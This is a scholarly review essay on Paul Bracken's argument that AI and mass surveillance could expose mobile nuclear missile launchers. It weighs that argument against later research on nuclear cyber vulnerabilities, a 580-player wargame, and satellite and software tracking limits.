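Better tracking could also calm a crisis, though Bracken gives this less attention. He suggests that software might distinguish a routine missile movement from a serious one by checking whether the warhead units are close to the missiles. An enemy that could see the warheads still in storage would have less reason to strike. This effect depends largely on whether the enemy trusts the information and whether it fears that the next step will come too quickly to stop.

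The nearest precedent is the American dispersal of bombers in 1962, which did not provoke a Soviet attack. That is some comfort, but it is only one case. Bracken notes that the United States did not know where all the Soviet missiles were in 1962, especially those in Europe, whereas in a future crisis one side may be able to locate the other's missiles precisely and destroy them with conventional weapons. That could make an early attack much more tempting.

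### Faked evidence and attacks on command systems

In 2017 Bracken doubted that governments would trust deception, but by 2020 he expected them to use AI to make it more convincing. He singles out generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another tries to detect them, so that the fakes improve. A missile force could use these networks to create false images, voices and radio messages that support the same false story. Because these would all come from a single source, they would count as only one report, as with the decoy convoy described earlier.

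Bracken's commercial example is Uber, which showed phantom cars to regulators trying to catch its unlicensed drivers. He also considers how China or Russia, as outsiders, might fake a North Korean nuclear alert to distract the United States during a crisis over Taiwan or the Baltic. AI-made deception would therefore not always protect the missiles. An attacker might hold back because it cannot trust its picture of the situation, or it might believe a false alarm and strike.

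The 2020 report also returns to the threat that the 2017 essay had set aside. Bracken writes that an insider with a flash drive could disrupt a missile force's communications, misdirect its orders or interfere with the locks on its warheads. Attacks on the power grid could strand trucks because nobody could pump fuel. He argues that massive cyberattacks, together with conventional and nuclear strikes, are making a first strike a plausible threat again "in a way not seen since the 1980s".

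He supports this with reports that an insider planted the Stuxnet virus in Iran, and with his own conversations with British nuclear planners and the American commands responsible for nuclear forces and cyber operations. These conversations are good evidence that officials are very worried, but weaker evidence that such an attack would work.

An attack on command systems could also defeat its own purpose. A blackout would disable many of the phones and cameras the attacker uses to follow the convoys. If crews have permission to fire when they lose contact with headquarters, cutting their communications could cause the launch the attacker wants to prevent. Bracken notes that neither superpower attacked the other's nuclear command and control during the Cold War, and he counts this among the choices that kept the rivalry from becoming more dangerous. He offers no plan for restoring such restraint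 but, following Kahn, hopes that discussing the danger early will at least gain time.

### The 2026 commentary

Bracken (2026) makes a broader and gloomier claim in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, also published in *Orbis*. He expects international security to become "intrinsically more dangerous, perhaps unacceptably so" over the next 15 years, whatever policies particular governments adopt. He gives three causes: new military technologies, many of them linked by AI; the return of nuclear weapons to competition between states; and the spread of wealth and advanced technology to more countries. He defines AI as computer systems doing tasks that typically require human intelligence.

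In 2026, Bracken's longer list of targets that survive by moving or hiding includes aircraft carriers, airplanes, submarines, satellites and groups of leaders as well as mobile missiles. Most of these had appeared in the 2020 report, which described China's efforts to track American ships and warned of strikes on political leaders, but he now presents them as a single problem that AI can help solve.

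The longer list raises the stakes, because American deterrence relies heavily on submarines. It also stretches the evidence, because Bracken's original case rested on the particular weaknesses of truck convoys. License plate readers can't detect a submerged submarine, and searchers mostly have to listen for it. Satellites follow orbits that other countries can calculate, so finding them is often the easy part. AI may help in all these cases, but success against one kind of target is weak evidence of success against another.

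The commentary also reuses the 2016 example of a car insurer. The insurer originally estimated the risk of an accident, but in the 2026 version it uses a phone app to learn a customer's habits. The app can record where the car goes and how the driving changes after an hour or two at a pub, and it can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken calls the example "highly suggestive" of what the American and Chinese militaries are doing. The analogy has the same weakness as in 2016, because the driver has agreed to be tracked.

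AI strengthens Bracken's argument where the problem is too much information. It can sort reports that no staff could read in time, move sensors as the situation changes, and learn what a force normally does. It also makes the search for missiles harder for the other side to detect and leaves leaders less time to correct mistakes. The missiles are no tougher than they were in 2016, but an attacker still has to find nearly all of them at once. AI may be least reliable at that task because it has no record of a full dispersal to learn from.

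## How scholars responded and what the evidence shows, 2017 to 2026

Two later studies of nuclear hacking cite the *Orbis* article, but neither discusses its argument about tracking missiles. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, list it in a footnote with works by James Acton, Futter, Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay. The footnote supports the claim that most scholars of the subject see cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command and control as the most dangerous result of the digital revolution. That view describes Futter's work fairly well, but not the *Orbis* article.

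Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, cites the article again for the claim that cyber operations can make striking first attractive. This is closer to what Bracken wrote, but Schneider traces the danger to governments that no longer trust their command systems or their information about events, while Bracken traced it to launchers that an enemy can see. Research on hacked command systems therefore tests only a small part of his argument, though some of that research is relevant to how leaders might behave if tracking launchers worked.

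### An advantage that has to stay secret

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, describe a different route to war. They begin with the point that a nuclear missile loses little of its effectiveness when a government reveals it, because a rival that knows all about it still can't reliably stop it. A cyberattack, however, usually depends on a flaw that the victim would fix if it knew. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and its targets could patch the flaws within weeks of its discovery.

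Suppose one country secretly gains the ability to block another's launch orders. In a crisis it stands firm, because it has less to fear from retaliation. The other country also stands firm, because it thinks its deterrent works. The first could end the standoff by proving that the weapons are useless, but the proof would help its rival repair them. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. What happens in their account depends on whether an attack has succeeded and on what the target knows:

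| What the target detects | Its command system is intact | An attacker has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| A problem it cannot fix | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire early | The rival can coerce it, or the target may fire early |
| A problem it fixes | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

They expect the danger to be greatest between unequal rivals, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger side is better at hacking and the weaker side is less likely to notice that it has been hacked.

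This argument is mostly deductive. Its main historical example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War program known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. The program reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices. The documents suggest that American planners wanted this capability, but they are not evidence that it would have worked. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, also stresses that remote access to these systems is hard to gain, even though rivals have good reasons to try.

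Bracken sees the danger as coming largely from a government that knows or suspects its missiles are exposed, while Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about one that does not know. Tracking also depends on secrecy, since a government that learned of beacons along its roads would remove them. But a country that tracks missiles through many sources could reveal one and keep the rest secret. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, the United States did something similar in the Cold War when it let the Soviet Union know that it could sink missile submarines and hit mobile missiles, without revealing the important details. Tracking may therefore be easier than hacking to use as an open threat.

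### What 580 players did

Between 2018 and 2020, Schneider and colleagues ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to test how people react to hacked command systems. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power equal in strength to its neighbor, "Other State". In the first scenario, the neighbor stirs up a revolt and seizes control of a border region. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote one plan for each scenario and faced no live opponent.

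The researchers varied whether a team could attack the other side's nuclear command system and whether it learned that the other side could attack its own. In both cases, the briefing described an attack that would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A control group had neither this capability nor this vulnerability.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The results of the second were:

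| Team's situation | Number of teams | Share using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Could attack, own system secure | 24 | 21 percent |
| Could attack, own system vulnerable | 26 | 11 percent |
| Could not attack, own system vulnerable | 23 | 0 |
| Could not attack, own system secure | 24 | 0 |

These percentages represent only about five and three teams. Even so, if having the cyberattack made no difference, there would be well under a 1 in 100 chance that all eight teams were among those that had it. But the gap between five and three could easily be luck.

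The cyberattack also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the other side's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other means such as air strikes. About 30 percent of the teams that had no cyber weapon included one in their plans. Players trusted the cyberattack far more than the briefing justified, and many called it a less escalatory option.

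Vulnerability mostly encouraged restraint. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyberattack of its own, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the weakness made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. But some teams protected their ability to retaliate by automating it or giving junior commanders launch authority. One team ordered those commanders to retaliate if an attack on the command system succeeded, even if there had been no nuclear attack. That order resembles the last step in Bracken's dispersal sequence, in which crews may fire if they lose contact with headquarters.

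The game tested an extreme form of the disabling attacks Futter described. The designers chose a cyberattack much more powerful than they thought likely, so that if even this attack changed nothing, they could rule out an effect. Only 16 percent of players described themselves as nuclear experts. The two countries also had equal forces that included aircraft, submarines and land-based missiles, so the results apply less to a small state whose nuclear force depends on a few dozen trucks.

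They also provide no direct evidence about tracking, and the restraint may not carry over. Some players held back because they doubted their weapons would work. A missile crew that knows it has been found can still fire until the enemy's strike arrives, so it has a stronger reason to hurry. The overconfidence is more likely to carry over. A leader looking at a map that seems to show every launcher could trust it as readily as these players trusted their cyberattack. On this evidence, the tempted attacker in Bracken's account deserves at least as much attention as the frightened defender.

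### Networks with many sensors and few hubs

In her 2026 article, Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a nuclear network is built. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one or two can disable it. An attacker that expects this has a reason to strike first. A network with many small parts and several routes between them survives damage better but is more complicated and expensive. If nuclear and conventional forces share the network, a country fighting a conventional war may accidentally damage its enemy's nuclear system.

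Modern surveillance combines both designs. It has so many sensors that hacking one satellite or aircraft achieves little, and software can discard false reports by comparing them with others. But the data flows into a few processing centers. Schneider thinks the most dangerous attack would leave those centers running but corrupt their data, so that officers no longer knew what to believe. With forces on alert and launch authority already delegated, that confusion could lead to accidental nuclear use.

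Schneider accepts that analyzing so much data could make mobile launchers easier to target, but does not estimate how much easier. Her article draws hypotheses from network theory and applies them mainly to American systems, without testing them against cases. Her reasoning exposes a weakness in Bracken's search system, which has the same network structure. A defender gains little by blinding a few roadside cameras, but could gain much more by corrupting the database that combines their data, if it can get access.

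### How well satellites can follow a truck

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, examine the tracking problem, but they concentrate on satellites and software and say little about the phones and license plate readers that interested Bracken. They find that satellites have become much cheaper and more numerous. The American company Planet operated 21 SkySat imaging satellites that photographed a given place about six times a day on average, and it planned to raise that to 30. If the photographs were evenly spaced, a truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could cover 160 kilometers between them at six a day and about 32 kilometers at 30 a day.

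Ordinary cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year. They conclude that even continuous photography from space should not seriously threaten a nuclear force.

Radar works at night and through cloud, so it matters more. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile missile launchers. The system would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area 20 to 40 percent of the time, and watched for fairly fast-moving vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time under the most favorable assumptions. Imaging an area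 75 percent of the time, in enough detail to show objects a meter across, would have taken 88 satellites.

By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each can search only about a hundredth as much ground as a large one. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, not far below the roughly $1 billion that the budget office estimated for each additional large satellite. But a hundred satellites spread around the Earth can return to the same place much more often than one large satellite can. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

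### The dispute over AI

Watching a road is useful only if someone can recognize a launcher on it. Bracken expects AI to do this by combining many weak clues. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press share part of his view. As Schneider and colleagues note, they argue that new technology is making attacks on nuclear forces more feasible, or at least making them seem so. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that software will be reliable enough against an opponent that is trying to fool it.

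Their simplest objection is that even if a program mistook only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers, it could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies roughly a million other vehicles for each launcher, which is plausible in a large country. Bracken would respond by checking each suspect with a different kind of sensor. If a second check had the same error rate and its errors were independent, it would cut the false targets from 100 per launcher to one for every 100 launchers. The objection is therefore much weaker against a system that combines independent sources.

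Deception can undermine that independence. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launch vehicle looked like a common freight truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. A sharper photograph or a radar image would not easily reveal it. A government could also set up hundreds of false radio transmitters for each real one and use AI to make their messages convincing. The searcher would then need clues that are harder to fake, such as the movements of warhead crews.

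Fetter and Sankaran also report a US Air Force experiment with software that looked for missiles. It did well on images like those it had trained on but failed when the sensor looked down from a steeper angle, where it was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. The test dates from 2021 or earlier, and AI has improved greatly since, so the figure is a poor guide to what software can do now. The underlying difficulty remains, because a government can keep its best disguises out of peacetime exercises, so that the searcher's software first has to recognize them in a crisis.

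Submarines, which Bracken also listed as exposed targets, look much safer. Fetter and Sankaran consider a hypothetical magnetic sensor that could detect a submarine 5 kilometers away, far beyond the few hundred meters they give for conventional instruments. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers of ocean and stay within range of Russia. Scanning that area once a day with such sensors would take about 10,000 drones in constant flight, or 100,000 underwater ones. Even with better software, a sensor would still have to be near the submarine.

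### Destroying what has been found

An attacker that locates a truck-mounted launcher still has to hit it before it moves away. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles launched from aircraft or submarines would need hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. The attacker could instead destroy every place the truck could have reached in that time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes up to a dozen nuclear warheads if the truck has to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or leave them. For 100 launchers, a dozen each comes to 1,200 warheads and three dozen each to 3,600. Gartzke and Lindsay count fewer than 5,000 warheads deployed by all the nuclear powers together in 2016.

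The attacker could instead send new directions to missiles in flight. The United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. The drones and conventional cruise missiles Bracken discusses avoid the nuclear risk, but they must be launched close to the target. That is easier against North Korea than against launchers in central Russia or western China. His argument is therefore strongest for small countries within reach of a powerful enemy's aircraft.

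The hunts for Iraqi Scud launchers in 1991 and Iranian launchers since June 2025 offer only limited evidence about the larger powers. In both, the attackers controlled the air and the launchers carried conventional missiles. Aircraft could stay over the search area. They cannot do this over Russia or China in peacetime, and in wartime they would face great risk from air defenses. The attackers also had time to learn from their mistakes. In 1991 the American Patriot missile defense system needed eleven software changes to cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight. A country trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have no time for such corrections. Even destroying a very high share of launchers over several weeks would not show that an attacker could destroy the same share in the first hour, before the rest fired.

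Bracken's warning about dispersal has more support. Fetter and Sankaran think satellites that cannot track launchers continuously might still detect a force preparing to leave its bases. If leaders already believed war was coming, detecting these preparations could tempt them to strike before the launchers dispersed. The attacker would need to watch only a limited number of known sites, which is much easier than searching a country's roads.

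His prediction of an arms race is harder to judge. China's growing arsenal is consistent with it, but growth alone doesn't show that Chinese leaders fear their launchers will be found, because more missiles would also help against American missile defenses. Fetter and Sankaran think those defenses are probably the main reason Russia and China developed long-range nuclear glide weapons. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese decision that made sense only as a response to tracking, such as heavy spending on decoys and disguised launchers. Fetter and Sankaran expect that a capable country could hide its launchers this way, but they leave open whether its leaders would trust concealment enough to do without a larger arsenal.
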